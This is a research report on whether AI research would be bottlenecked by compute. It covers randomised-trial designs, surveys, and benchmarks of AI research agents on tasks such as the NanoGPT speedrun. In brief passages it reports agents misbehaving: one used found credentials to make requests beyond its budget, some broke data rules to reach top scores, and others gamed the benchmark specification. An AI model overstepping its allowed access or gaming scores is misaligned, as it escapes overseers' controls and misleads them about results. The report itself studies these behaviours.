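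In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with this structure on AI coding agents. They saved 320 failed attempts at programming tasks and let models retry them with all eight combinations of three resources: time to think, information about the task, and feedback from tests. They needed all eight to measure how each resource changes the value of the others. The trial doesn't estimate σ, because what they call "computation" is thinking, which this report counts as research labour.

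It does show that when a score has a maximum, two resources can look like substitutes merely because there is no room left to improve. Suppose the baseline scores 60 out of 100 and either resource alone raises this to 80. If σ is 1, the product rule predicts 107 for both together, but no team can score more than 100, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that σ is above 1.

The four arms also can't show which kind of compute matters. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on whether they counted raw compute or near-frontier experiments. Two extra arms could help to decide between these measures. Some teams would get ten times the compute. Others would get the same increase but have to improve a model that takes ten times as much compute to train. If raw compute matters, the two groups should progress at about the same speed. If near-frontier experiments matter, the second group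 should do no better than the baseline teams, because it can run no more experiments close to the size of its target model than they can. Larger models might also be harder to improve for other reasons, which would make the result harder to interpret.

### How big the change has to be

The trouble with doubling is that very different values of σ predict almost the same result. With equal weights, the CES formula from earlier becomes:

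F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Keep compute at K = 1 and assume λ = 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and doubling labour gives F = 1/(½ + ¼) = 1.33. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |

Doubling the staff gives a gain of 33%, 41% or 46% in the three cases, and an experimenter has to tell these apart. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 on compute, the gains are even closer together, at 20%, 26% and 29%. A tenfold increase in staff separates the three cases clearly.

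How much this matters depends on how noisy research is. Suppose that, with the same budget, a team is typically about 1.6 times faster or slower than the average (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm of speed). For an 80% chance of telling two values of σ apart at the usual 5% significance level, a four-arm trial needs about this many teams in total:

31.4 × (0.5 ÷ gap)²

The gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two speeds predicted for the labour arm. If labour is doubled, the gap between the predictions for σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 is only 0.059.

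| Size of the change in every arm | Teams needed to tell σ = 0.5 from σ = 1 | Teams needed to tell σ = 1 from σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2,300 | 8,800 |
| 3-fold | 380 | 1,400 |
| 10-fold | 28 | 80 |

The spread of 0.5 is a guess, and doubling it would quadruple every number in the table. Research results can be noisy. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needs 2.3 times less experiment compute than the best human experts, but the 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37, even though they ran the model six times on each of seven tasks. Some of that uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. Giving every team the same goal removes that part, but then the result applies only to that goal.

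Trials that test big changes are also cheaper overall, because they need fewer teams. A team of five at $150 an hour costs about $120,000 a month. A one-month trial with 2,300 teams, half of them doubled in size, would cost about $410 million in pay, more than half of OpenAI's salary bill for 2024. A one-month trial with 28 teams, half of them ten times the normal size, would cost about $18 million. Neither figure includes the cost of compute.

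### Difficulties with real teams

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have run or registered such a trial. Cunningham and colleagues still list field experiments inside AI companies as future work. In one of the closest registered trials, *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026) plan to give an AI research tool to a random half of a group of junior economists. They will not vary the number of researchers or their compute.

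Even 28 comparable teams would be hard to find, because only a few companies work on the largest models and their teams specialise in different areas. A company would also have to take researchers away from its own priorities, and it might not want to publish what it learned.

University teams are easier to recruit, but a trial's results may depend on how much compute its teams are used to. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. If the budget for their current project doubled, 52% said they would hire people first, and about a fifth said they would buy compute first. Academics and industry researchers differed little on such questions, but people who already used a lot of compute differed from the rest in wanting more of it. A trial on teams with modest compute needs could therefore understate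 the importance of compute at a frontier company.

Teams also need time to adapt. A group given ten times the staff will spend its first weeks dividing up the work, and a group that loses most of its compute won't yet have good tools for learning from small experiments. A short trial therefore measures a short-run σ, which is probably too low, as with the factory estimates. The experimenter could let teams settle in before measurement begins, or check whether the labour arm's lead grows from month to month. Whitfill also suggests that σ itself may fall as the field develops. An explosion could then begin and die out once σ dropped below 1, and a single trial would not reveal this.

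Researchers on different teams also share ideas, and companies usually want them to. If baseline teams copy discoveries from better-resourced teams, every other arm's advantage over the baseline shrinks. If all the gains shrink by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, the estimate of λ is too low, but the product rule still correctly shows whether σ is above or below 1. In practice, the best discoveries probably spread fastest, which would distort the estimate of σ as well. Keeping the teams at separate sites would reduce copying, but it would also cut them off from the exchange of ideas that normally speeds up research.

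Some researchers may refuse to take part. In a recent trial of AI tools, METR (2026) found that more developers were declining to join because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. In a compute trial, the researchers most likely to refuse a low-compute arm, or to drop out of it, are those whose ideas need a lot of compute. Without them, the results would make compute look less necessary than it is.

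METR could not reliably measure working time when developers ran several AI agents at once. Agents would also cause a problem in a compute trial, because a team could use its extra compute to run more of them, which would in effect increase its labour too. The experimenter would need to set separate compute limits for experiments and for agents.

Choosing the goal is also difficult, because it should matter to real AI development, have no maximum score that teams could reach, and be hard to achieve by cheating. Every team also needs to work on the same version of it with the same AI tools. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run randomised trials of AI assistance. The solutions it describes include standard libraries of tasks and tracking versions of the evaluation software. Both would help, but a standard task is likely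 to be smaller and tidier than the research a frontier company cares about.

### Cheaper versions of the trial

The trial could also cut teams' budgets instead of raising them. Under the CES formula, a team with its usual staff and a tenth of its compute works at 0.18, 0.32 or 0.43 of its normal speed, for σ = 0.5, 1 or 2. The ratios between these speeds are the same as for a tenfold increase in labour, so the trial distinguishes between the values of σ equally well. If the other arms also use cuts, the pay for 28 teams falls from $18 million to about $1.8 million. The experimenter doesn't have to recruit anyone, and teams in the low-compute arm have more labour per unit of compute, as in an intelligence explosion.

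But researchers may need a minimum amount of compute to learn anything. If some useful experiments don't fit into a tenth of the usual budget, the trial's estimate of σ will be too low for companies with huge clusters. Labour has a similar problem. A tenth of a five-person team is half a person, so the low-labour arms would need larger teams to start with, or people working half a day a week.

**Crossover periods.** Each team can work under all four budgets in random order, so the experimenter can compare the team with itself. If half of the variation in speed comes from lasting differences between teams, the trial needs only an eighth as many teams, and the 380 teams for a threefold change become about 48. Total work falls by only half, because each team takes part for four periods. Teams remember what they learned while they had plenty of compute, so each period would need a new goal, and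 the goals would have to be about equally hard.

Using smaller tasks would allow an experiment to include many more teams. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, an experimenter could pay a team about $25,000 to find a 10% improvement, and the training time would provide a clear score. However, a discovery on a small model may not help a large one, and the value of compute could be quite different when each experiment uses little of it.

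The first of these changes seems the most useful because it makes a tenfold change affordable, while crossover periods and small tasks mainly allow more teams to take part.

### Replacing people with AI agents

Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, which solves several problems. An experimenter can start hundreds of identical agents, prevent them from exchanging ideas, change their number overnight and reduce their compute without having to persuade anyone.

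Existing benchmarks come close to the experiment needed to estimate σ. In *TasteVal*, a researcher may use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a common AI chip, within 120 hours of real time. The AI's thinking does not count towards the compute budget. The experimenter would also have to limit thinking, and vary the two budgets independently.

The amount of compute needed looks manageable. Jaffe and Sherburn did about 950 runs, which could have used up to 38,000 chip-hours. If results vary about as much between agent runs as we assumed above for teams, a trial that cut budgets to a third would need 380 runs and at most about 10,000 chip-hours.

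*RSIGym* (2026) is an environment for AI research agents in which the experimenter can change an agent's total budget while keeping everything else the same. The agent divides the budget between generating data, training models and evaluating them. Changing the total budget shows how results depend on total resources, but measuring σ would require separate budgets for thinking and for experiments.

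The experimenter must also decide whether "more compute" means longer runs or more chips. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run lets an agent learn from its results more often, whereas a larger cluster only lets it run more experiments at once. Doubling the hours might therefore help more than doubling the chips. A company with fixed hardware could not get more of either, so a trial meant to predict an explosion should probably vary the number of chips and keep the time the same.

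For predicting an intelligence explosion, agents are in one respect better subjects than people, since they would be doing the research. But today's agents may be worse than future ones at replacing experiments with careful thought, so a trial could underestimate σ for future agents. Copies of the same model may also keep having the same ideas, which would reduce λ. One measurement would soon be out of date. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether σ rises as AI systems improve, which may be more informative than any single estimate.

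### Asking managers

The cheapest substitute Cunningham and colleagues propose is a survey. It would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, twice the compute and the same researchers, and twice as much of both. These questions match the three treated arms of the trial, so the same arithmetic applies to the answers.

Suppose a manager answers 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9. The last number implies that λ is about 0.93. The product of the first two is 1.95, which is more than 1.9, so σ appears to be above 1. If the manager had rounded the last answer to 2.0, σ would appear to be below 1. Few people know their own team well enough to tell 1.9 from 2.0. Averaging many answers would reduce random errors but would not help if most managers rounded in the same direction.

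Asking about a tenfold change would separate the hypotheses much better, but few managers have seen their staff grow tenfold on fixed compute. Questions about cuts may work better, because many managers have been short of compute and can recall how much it slowed them down.

The wording of the question matters too. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The answers to these two questions can differ because people with better tools choose different tasks. Managers with twice the staff would probably choose different projects as well. It would be clearer to name a goal and ask how long the team would need to reach it under each budget.

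People can also be wrong about what would help them. As described earlier, the five researchers interviewed by Forethought gave inconsistent answers about a much larger increase in labour. AI models make similar mistakes. Lyu and colleagues let models choose one resource before retrying a failed task. Three of the four most capable models asked for test feedback at least 95% of the time, and they improved less than they would have by choosing at random. Managers know far more about their work than these models knew about their tasks, but a manager's preference for a resource is still weak evidence of its effect.

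The question that Gelles and colleagues asked has a different limitation. What a researcher would buy first with a doubled budget shows which resource seems more valuable now, but not how fast that value would fall as the resource became plentiful, which depends on σ. The three-question survey at least addresses that rate of decline. It should be feasible inside a frontier company, since OpenAI staff have already stated trade-offs between agents, compute and headcount.

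A small agent trial could make the survey more useful. Managers could predict its results beforehand, and the survey analysis could then give more weight to the answers of those who predicted well.

### The slow corporations argument

A thought experiment about slow corporations tries to get at the same question without any data. It compares three imaginary companies that have the same total amount of compute:

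| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier company | Mixed, with some of the best | Among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research. Its 50 years of working time represent AIs that think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp has far fewer staff than NormalCorp, and they work much more slowly.

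Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. The argument's proponents guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they conclude it should bring at least a similar gain. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

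This step depends on symmetry, which the CES formula does not guarantee. Ignore differences in quality, give labour and compute equal weight and set λ to 1. SlowCorp then has 250 times less labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more:

| Progress compared with NormalCorp | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 0.8% | 6% | 28% |
| AutomatedCorp | 2 times | 50 times | 650 times |

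When σ is 0.5, SlowCorp achieves almost nothing, but AutomatedCorp is only twice as fast as NormalCorp. Losing staff slows research most when σ is low, so a sceptic can agree that losing most of the staff would be a disaster and still expect little from adding more.

Proponents reply that they see no reason why the benefits of better labour should run out at exactly the level humans happen to have reached. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people and had only mediocre researchers could use the sceptic's argument to predict that researchers like ours would hardly do research any faster than they do, and they would be wrong.

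One possible answer is that AI companies already spend heavily on both researchers and compute, which suggests that neither is close to worthless at the margin. The aliens, by contrast, would presumably have idle chips and no reason to buy more. If companies today are near a balance between the two inputs and σ is low, more labour would soon stop helping. But this answer assumes the aliens' chips would sit idle, and even slow researchers could use spare compute to run huge automated searches. If that works well, compute can replace labour and σ isn't so low.

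People may also overestimate how badly SlowCorp would do. A company suddenly left with one week and 800 people would be in chaos, because its methods assume a much larger workforce. If it had always worked that way, it would have automated more of its experiments and found ways to train models in days. People who picture the sudden change are imagining a short-run σ, but AutomatedCorp would have 50 years of thinking time to adjust.

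People can judge the changes in the manager survey from experience, but those changes are too small to separate the hypotheses. The changes in the slow corporations are more than large enough for that purpose, but nobody has experienced anything like them. A trial that cut compute to a tenth would test a change of intermediate size. But labour per unit of compute rises 2,500-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, which is almost three and a half tenfold steps. The trial would cover only one of these steps, so a forecast for the rest would have to assume that σ stays the same.

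## What AI agents achieve as their budget grows

No company has yet randomly assigned research budgets to its staff, but several groups have set budgets for AI agents. Experimenters can easily copy agents, hold them to an exact budget, and restart them from any earlier point, whereas a person who has solved a problem can't attempt it again without knowing the solution.

Most of these experiments measure how much an agent achieves for a given sum of money. They provide good evidence on what AI adds to research output, but so far poor evidence on σ.

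### Where the two cost curves cross

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers produce the same improvement on a task. Below that budget, the agent produces more improvement than people would for the same money. To find the horizon, the experimenter estimates what improvements cost when people make them, plots what the agent achieves as its spending rises, and looks for the budget where the two curves cross.

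METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, where contributors had cut the training time of a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They remembered spending 142 hours on a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from the code and the discussion around it. These estimates were too low where METR could check them (for example, 7 hours for a record that had taken 40), so METR multiplied them by 1.58. That gave about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

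The true figure is probably higher. One of the two contributors spent about another 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas in general. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average.

The cost of a 1% gain hardly changed while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the Jones equation, this would put β near 0, which would mean that ideas were not getting harder to find and that r was enormous. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The contributors were also improving their tools and borrowing from published papers, and the estimate leaves out the cost of producing those papers.

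METR started six models from the record of March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. This spending covered both running the model and running its experiments, and the experiments made up 70–90% of it in most runs. The mix was very different for people. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck.

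Two runs of the same training code take slightly different amounts of time, so a small measured speedup can be due to chance. METR therefore re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared in the re-runs. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ended with code about 1.5% faster, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with code about 1% faster.

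The horizon depends heavily on the human cost, so METR repeated the calculation with other values. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives the speed-up that the agent had reached at that point:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speed-up | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
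| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 gained 0.92% from its first $2,300 and almost nothing from the next $7,100. (The last figure for Opus 4.8 lies beyond the $10,000 budget, so it assumes that the curve stays flat.)

METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, because the agents had 32 chips available the whole time and ran more experiments than they needed. But the same figures imply that making the agents four times cheaper would raise the horizon only from $3,300 to $3,600 for Opus 4.8 and from $2,300 to $2,350 for GPT-5.5. Their performance would still level off at the same level, though they would spend less to reach it.

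Some of the gains were also of poor quality. The speedrun's maintainer would accept changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. People would have produced that much for about $2,250 and $1,250, respectively. The maintainer rejected one change that made training run past its planned end and stop as soon as the model reached the target score, which would not help anyone train a different model. Most of the acceptable changes adjusted settings.

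A company saves the most by stopping an agent before its horizon, at the point where the next dollar would buy as much progress from a person as from the agent. If it runs the agent all the way to the horizon, it saves nothing compared with hiring people.

### What makes a good test problem

METR lists eight criteria for a problem on which to measure an expenditure horizon. The speedrun meets most of them:

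| Criterion | The NanoGPT speedrun |
|---|---|
| It resembles frontier AI R&D | Partly. Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, has spread to very large models, but the speedrun's own model is tiny |
| Progress has one clear measure | Yes, the time needed to reach a fixed score |
| Progress is regular | Yes, over the last year |
| Data exist on what human progress costs | Roughly |
| Results are cheap to check | Fairly. A run takes under two minutes, but noise makes many repeats necessary |
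| Agents have not already improved the starting code | Not quite. An AI system produced at least one earlier record |
| The agent does not know later solutions | Yes, as far as METR could tell by questioning the models |
| The developer has not trained the model on the problem | Unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said |

The sixth and seventh criteria are hard to satisfy together. Old code contains no work by agents, but recent models were trained on text about the improvements that followed. METR first started its agents from a November 2024 record, but stopped using those runs as evidence after Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements".

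### Why a second run adds so little

If an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, it seems that a company could run it ten times and get ten times the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this fails. They picture improvements as apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person is slower and can reach the whole tree. With h for the share of apples within the robot's reach:

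apples remaining = h · e^(−a−p) + (1−h) · e^(−p)

Here a is the agent's effort and p is the person's, each measured as spending multiplied by the rate at which that spending finds apples. The agent's effort appears only in the first term, so increasing it has no effect on how many high apples are found.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples on a tree. With each $1,000, the agent picks 80% of the reachable apples still on the tree, and with the same amount a person picks 10% of all the apples left.

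| Total spent | Apples picked by the agent alone | Apples picked by a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 24.0% | 10.0% |
| $2,000 | 28.8% | 19.0% |
| $3,000 | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| $4,000 | 30.0% | 34.4% |

The curves cross at about $3,400, the agent's expenditure horizon. But after the first $1,000, spending another $1,000 on the agent adds only 4.8 percentage points, while spending it on a person would add 7.6. The best plan is therefore to use the agent briefly and then switch to people.

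In this model, earlier human work leaves the horizon unchanged because it removes the same proportion of high and low apples. Earlier work by agents shortens it. If another copy of the agent has already spent $1,000 on the tree, the horizon in the example drops from $3,400 to about $260. METR's starting code already included some improvements made by AI, so METR's horizons may be too short for the same reason.

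The model is a serious challenge to calculations that count AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, but if those copies all reach the same branches, most of them would find no apples left to pick. Progress would speed up with each new generation of agents, then return to the human pace. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each generation would have to reach enough new apples to make the next generation an even bigger improvement. Tadepalli makes a similar point, that efficiency without capability isn't enough.

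Cunningham and Shetty present the model as a simplification. It leaves out shortages of experiment compute and treats the tree as fixed, although a human discovery often creates new easy improvements for agents to find. In the model, agents make the easiest improvements first, so the average dollar spent on them achieves more than a dollar spent on people. *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) therefore concludes that agents' share of spending is a poor guide to their share of the value.

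Other experiments show similar limits. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents improved a language model after its initial training. Extra thinking raised scores on easier tests, but on a hard mathematics test, about 14 million additional tokens led to one more correct answer, which could have been due to chance. The agents used the tokens to refine their initial strategy instead of finding a better one.

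Repeating a run and keeping the best result helps a little. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, agents improved a program that predicts flight delays. A typical run raised the program's accuracy score from 0.715 to about 0.74, and the best of three runs scored 0.008 higher than a single run. Tripling the budget therefore increased the gain by roughly a third.

Restarts also provide a baseline for judging longer runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) expresses this baseline in Elo points, the units used to rate chess players. The best of ten independent runs will beat one further run ten times out of eleven, and odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points, so spending ten times the compute on restarts always gains 400 points. If a single run with ten times the compute gains less, the experimenter would have done better to restart the agent.

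### Longer runs and newer models

METR's models are no longer the best available. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect published 153 runs by 18 models in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. They worked on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents had no internet access and started from 3,290 steps, while the human record stood at 2,600. Here is the share of that gap that some of the models closed in their best runs:

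| Model | After 24 hours | At the end | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Returns clearly diminish. Fable 5 needed almost nine times as long to double the gain it made on its first day. But most of these curves have not flattened the way GPT-5.5's did in METR's study, and the ceiling is much higher for newer models. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect gave every model the same number of experiments or the same number of output tokens, so their lead didn't come only from running more experiments or producing more tokens.

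Even so, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning changes all resembled ones in the published literature. Fable 5's best run cut the number of steps by 17%. It used eight chips for 8.7 days, which would cost about $6,000 at $3.50 per chip-hour. At METR's rate of $2,500 per 1%, paying people for the same reduction would have cost about $43,000. But METR estimates that the earliest speedrun records, which mostly imported known techniques, cost about $200 per 1%, and at that rate the total would have been about $3,400. The lower figure seems the fairer comparison, since Fable 5 was largely rediscovering what people already knew.

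Progress beyond the human record looks far more expensive. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), two agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did about 10,000 training runs. The better one lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The two agents together used around 14,000 chip-hours, worth about $49,000 at the same price, although the company used otherwise idle chips. At METR's rate for human work, the same gain would cost $5,000.

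Fable also stood out from other models in a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly. According to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable beat the existing record by starting training on smaller images. Two other models got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule. One of them, a version of Opus, had listed smaller images as an option but never tried it.

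*RSIGym* covers the most recent models with published results of this kind. Its agents improve a small language model and the software around it, and each had $500 per benchmark for training, testing and generating data. Averaged over five benchmarks, Opus 5 closed 48% of the gap to a perfect score, the newer Opus 5.5 closed 45% and GPT-6 Astra closed 41%. These differences are weak evidence of which model is better, because each agent had only one run per benchmark.

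As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published NanoGPT results for GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current agents have no measured expenditure horizon. Their horizons are probably well above METR's figure of $3,300, given how far Fable 5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 in August.

### Separating thinking from experiments

An expenditure horizon adds the cost of thinking to the cost of experiments, so it can't show how far one can replace the other. The four-arm trial from the previous section would measure σ for agents if tokens and experiment compute had separate caps, but agents also allow a more direct test. With the starting code, target and time limit fixed, the experimenter halves the experiment compute and raises the token budget until the agent reaches the target again. Reaching the same target in the same time takes the same research effort F, so the comparison doesn't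 depend on λ or β.

The CES formula predicts how many times the original number of tokens the agent would need:

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and experiments have equal weight | No number is enough | 2 | 1.7 |
| Thinking has a weight of 0.09 | No number is enough | 1,100 | 16 |

The second row may be closer to reality. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day research campaign by agents that cost about $11,800, with 9% spent on the agents' own thinking. If the campaign used the cheapest mix, the weight of thinking would be 0.09, by the reasoning Ho and Whitfill applied to OpenAI's budget. But agents do not seem to choose the cheapest mix. In *ComputeWise* (2026), eight leading models used only 52% of their chip time for work that the answer needed. In one run, the tokens cost about $2 and the chips about $520. An agent that wastes half its compute could lose some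 of it and do just as well, which would make σ look higher than it is.

The experimenter would also have to tell each agent its budgets at the start and use separate runs for separate budgets instead of cutting a long run short, because an agent that expects to work for a week plans differently from one that expects to work for a day. The experimenter must also prevent agents from exceeding their budgets. During one RSIGym run, Opus 5 found login details for its own model and used them to make 15 requests outside its budget. The requests cost six cents, but an agent on a tight token budget could obtain extra labour in the same way.

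Money should not be the main obstacle, because the simulated chip in ComputeWise replays the results of recorded training runs, which lets an agent work through a research task without real hardware. But this only works for experiments that someone has already recorded, so an agent would still need a real chip to test a new idea.

Nobody appears to have published a trial that varies both budgets independently, but several studies come close to testing one of them. For the thinking budget, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six kinds of agent on 18 research tasks, giving each the same language model and allowing it to test 100 changes. Agents that used more tokens did not achieve significantly better results. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) varied how hard agents were set to think, and found that more tokens reliably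 led to longer code but not to better performance. In *PrimeScientist* (2026), raising the budget from 250,000 tokens to a million improved one agent's score on a task from 0.42 to 0.57, while a rival agent's score rose only from 0.52 to 0.54.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave agents that write research papers much more powerful chips. The average review score of their papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that compute was not the bottleneck. However, the reviewers were AI systems, which the study found too generous to papers by agents. RSIGym doubled the agents' budget for services to $1,000 without limiting their own thinking. Scores rose in three of four cases, though only slightly in two of them, and fell in the fourth. No agent spent its whole budget, so the experiment measured the effect of offering more money rather than of spending it.

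Two studies vary or limit several resources together. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula in which performance depends on how many agents work in parallel and for how long. Since the agents share a pool of chips, running more of them for the same time uses more compute as well as more labour. *EverMine* (2026), which studies agents that look for trading signals, tracks the use of six resources and deliberately does not convert them to a common unit.

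The weak effects of extra tokens don't show that σ is low. If thinking has a weight of 0.09 and σ is 1, doubling the tokens raises research effort by only 6%, which none of these studies could have detected. The weak effects of extra compute are harder to explain. When neither input helps, the agent has probably found every improvement it can, and the experiment cannot measure σ. A trial should therefore set its target well below the most the agent can achieve. For GPT-5.5 on the speedrun, that might mean a gain of 0.5% instead of 1%.

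### What could distort the results

Luck is a problem for all these comparisons. Identical Runs, Different Results found that comparing three runs of each of two agents put the weaker one ahead 28–44% of the time, and that reliable comparisons would have taken 39 to 113 runs of each. Prime Intellect started at least three runs of most models and continued only the most promising one after a day. By then, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, more than the 35 steps between the best runs of Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR had six long runs in total. The large gaps between old and new models are probably real, but the order of models with similar scores isn't reliable.

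High scores also need checking. In ten of the 312 main runs in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the agent broke the rules about which data it could use, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. When the experimenters tested the improved programs on flights from a later year, only a third of the gain over the starting code remained.

Prior training on a task can make an agent look better than it would on a new problem. METR can question a model and find that it recalls particular records, but this can't show whether its developer trained it on the speedrun for weeks.

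Each of these tasks also comes with a score that an agent can check repeatedly. Much of AI R&D has no such score, or yields one only after an expensive training run, so agents would probably do worse there. On the other hand, the experiments test only agents working alone. A person working with an agent might achieve more than either could separately, and measuring that requires a different kind of trial.

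Finally, an agent may not make full use of its budget. METR had to tell its agents to continue because they often declared themselves finished early, and one model in RSIGym spent only 6.5% of its budget.

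## Testing research judgement and open-ended research

The agents in the last section improved programs that came with a score, mostly by trying many small changes. Researchers also have to decide which problem is worth solving, which experiment would settle it, and when to give up on an idea. Many AI researchers call this judgement research taste. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing what to work towards, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to get there.

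### Why judgement matters when compute is scarce

A researcher who chooses experiments twice as well can learn as much from one chip as a colleague learns from two. Better judgement therefore multiplies experiment compute, K, by a factor q in the CES formula. If σ is 0.5, labour and compute have equal weight, and compute is fixed, adding agents can at most double a company's research effort. If those agents also choose experiments 2.3 times as well as people do, the limit rises to 4.6 times the starting level.

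A single improvement in judgement raises the limit only once, so judgement has to keep improving along with the software for progress to keep accelerating. Suppose q is proportional to A^τ, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies q by 2^τ. If labour is so abundant that only compute limits research, effort is proportional to q, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λτ−β). Progress then speeds up if τ × r is above 1. With r = 1.2, for example, judgement would have to improve about 1.8-fold every time efficiency doubled.

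Whitfill and Wu found that an explosion with σ below 1 requires ideas to get easier to find, but their model has no term for judgement. Anyone who expects a compute bottleneck to prevent an explosion also assumes that judgement will improve too slowly to offset the bottleneck.

### Measuring judgement in chip-hours

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure something close to q. It tests tactical judgement, meaning how well a person or model designs experiments and interprets the results once someone else has chosen the problem.

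TasteVal has eight tasks, which include selecting training data, fine-tuning models, predicting human preferences and defending a model against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, but they published one unused task. That task is to choose, from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, the best 500 million for training a small model.

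The coding agent that runs the experiments is always Claude Opus 4.8. It follows written descriptions without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, and it isn't allowed to fill in missing decisions or suggest what to try next. This separates judgement from coding skill. It doesn't seem to hold back the models being tested, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote its own code. Each submission gets a visible score on one set of data, but the final result depends on a hidden set.

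For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each had research experience related to their task and was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the literature beforehand. They had the same 40 chip-hours as the models and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task.

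The multiplier compares the compute that two runs needed to reach the same score. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, the model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over six runs of each task and then over the tasks. A model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another would have an overall multiplier of √(4 × 0.5), or about 1.4.

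| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score, with the expert baseline at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
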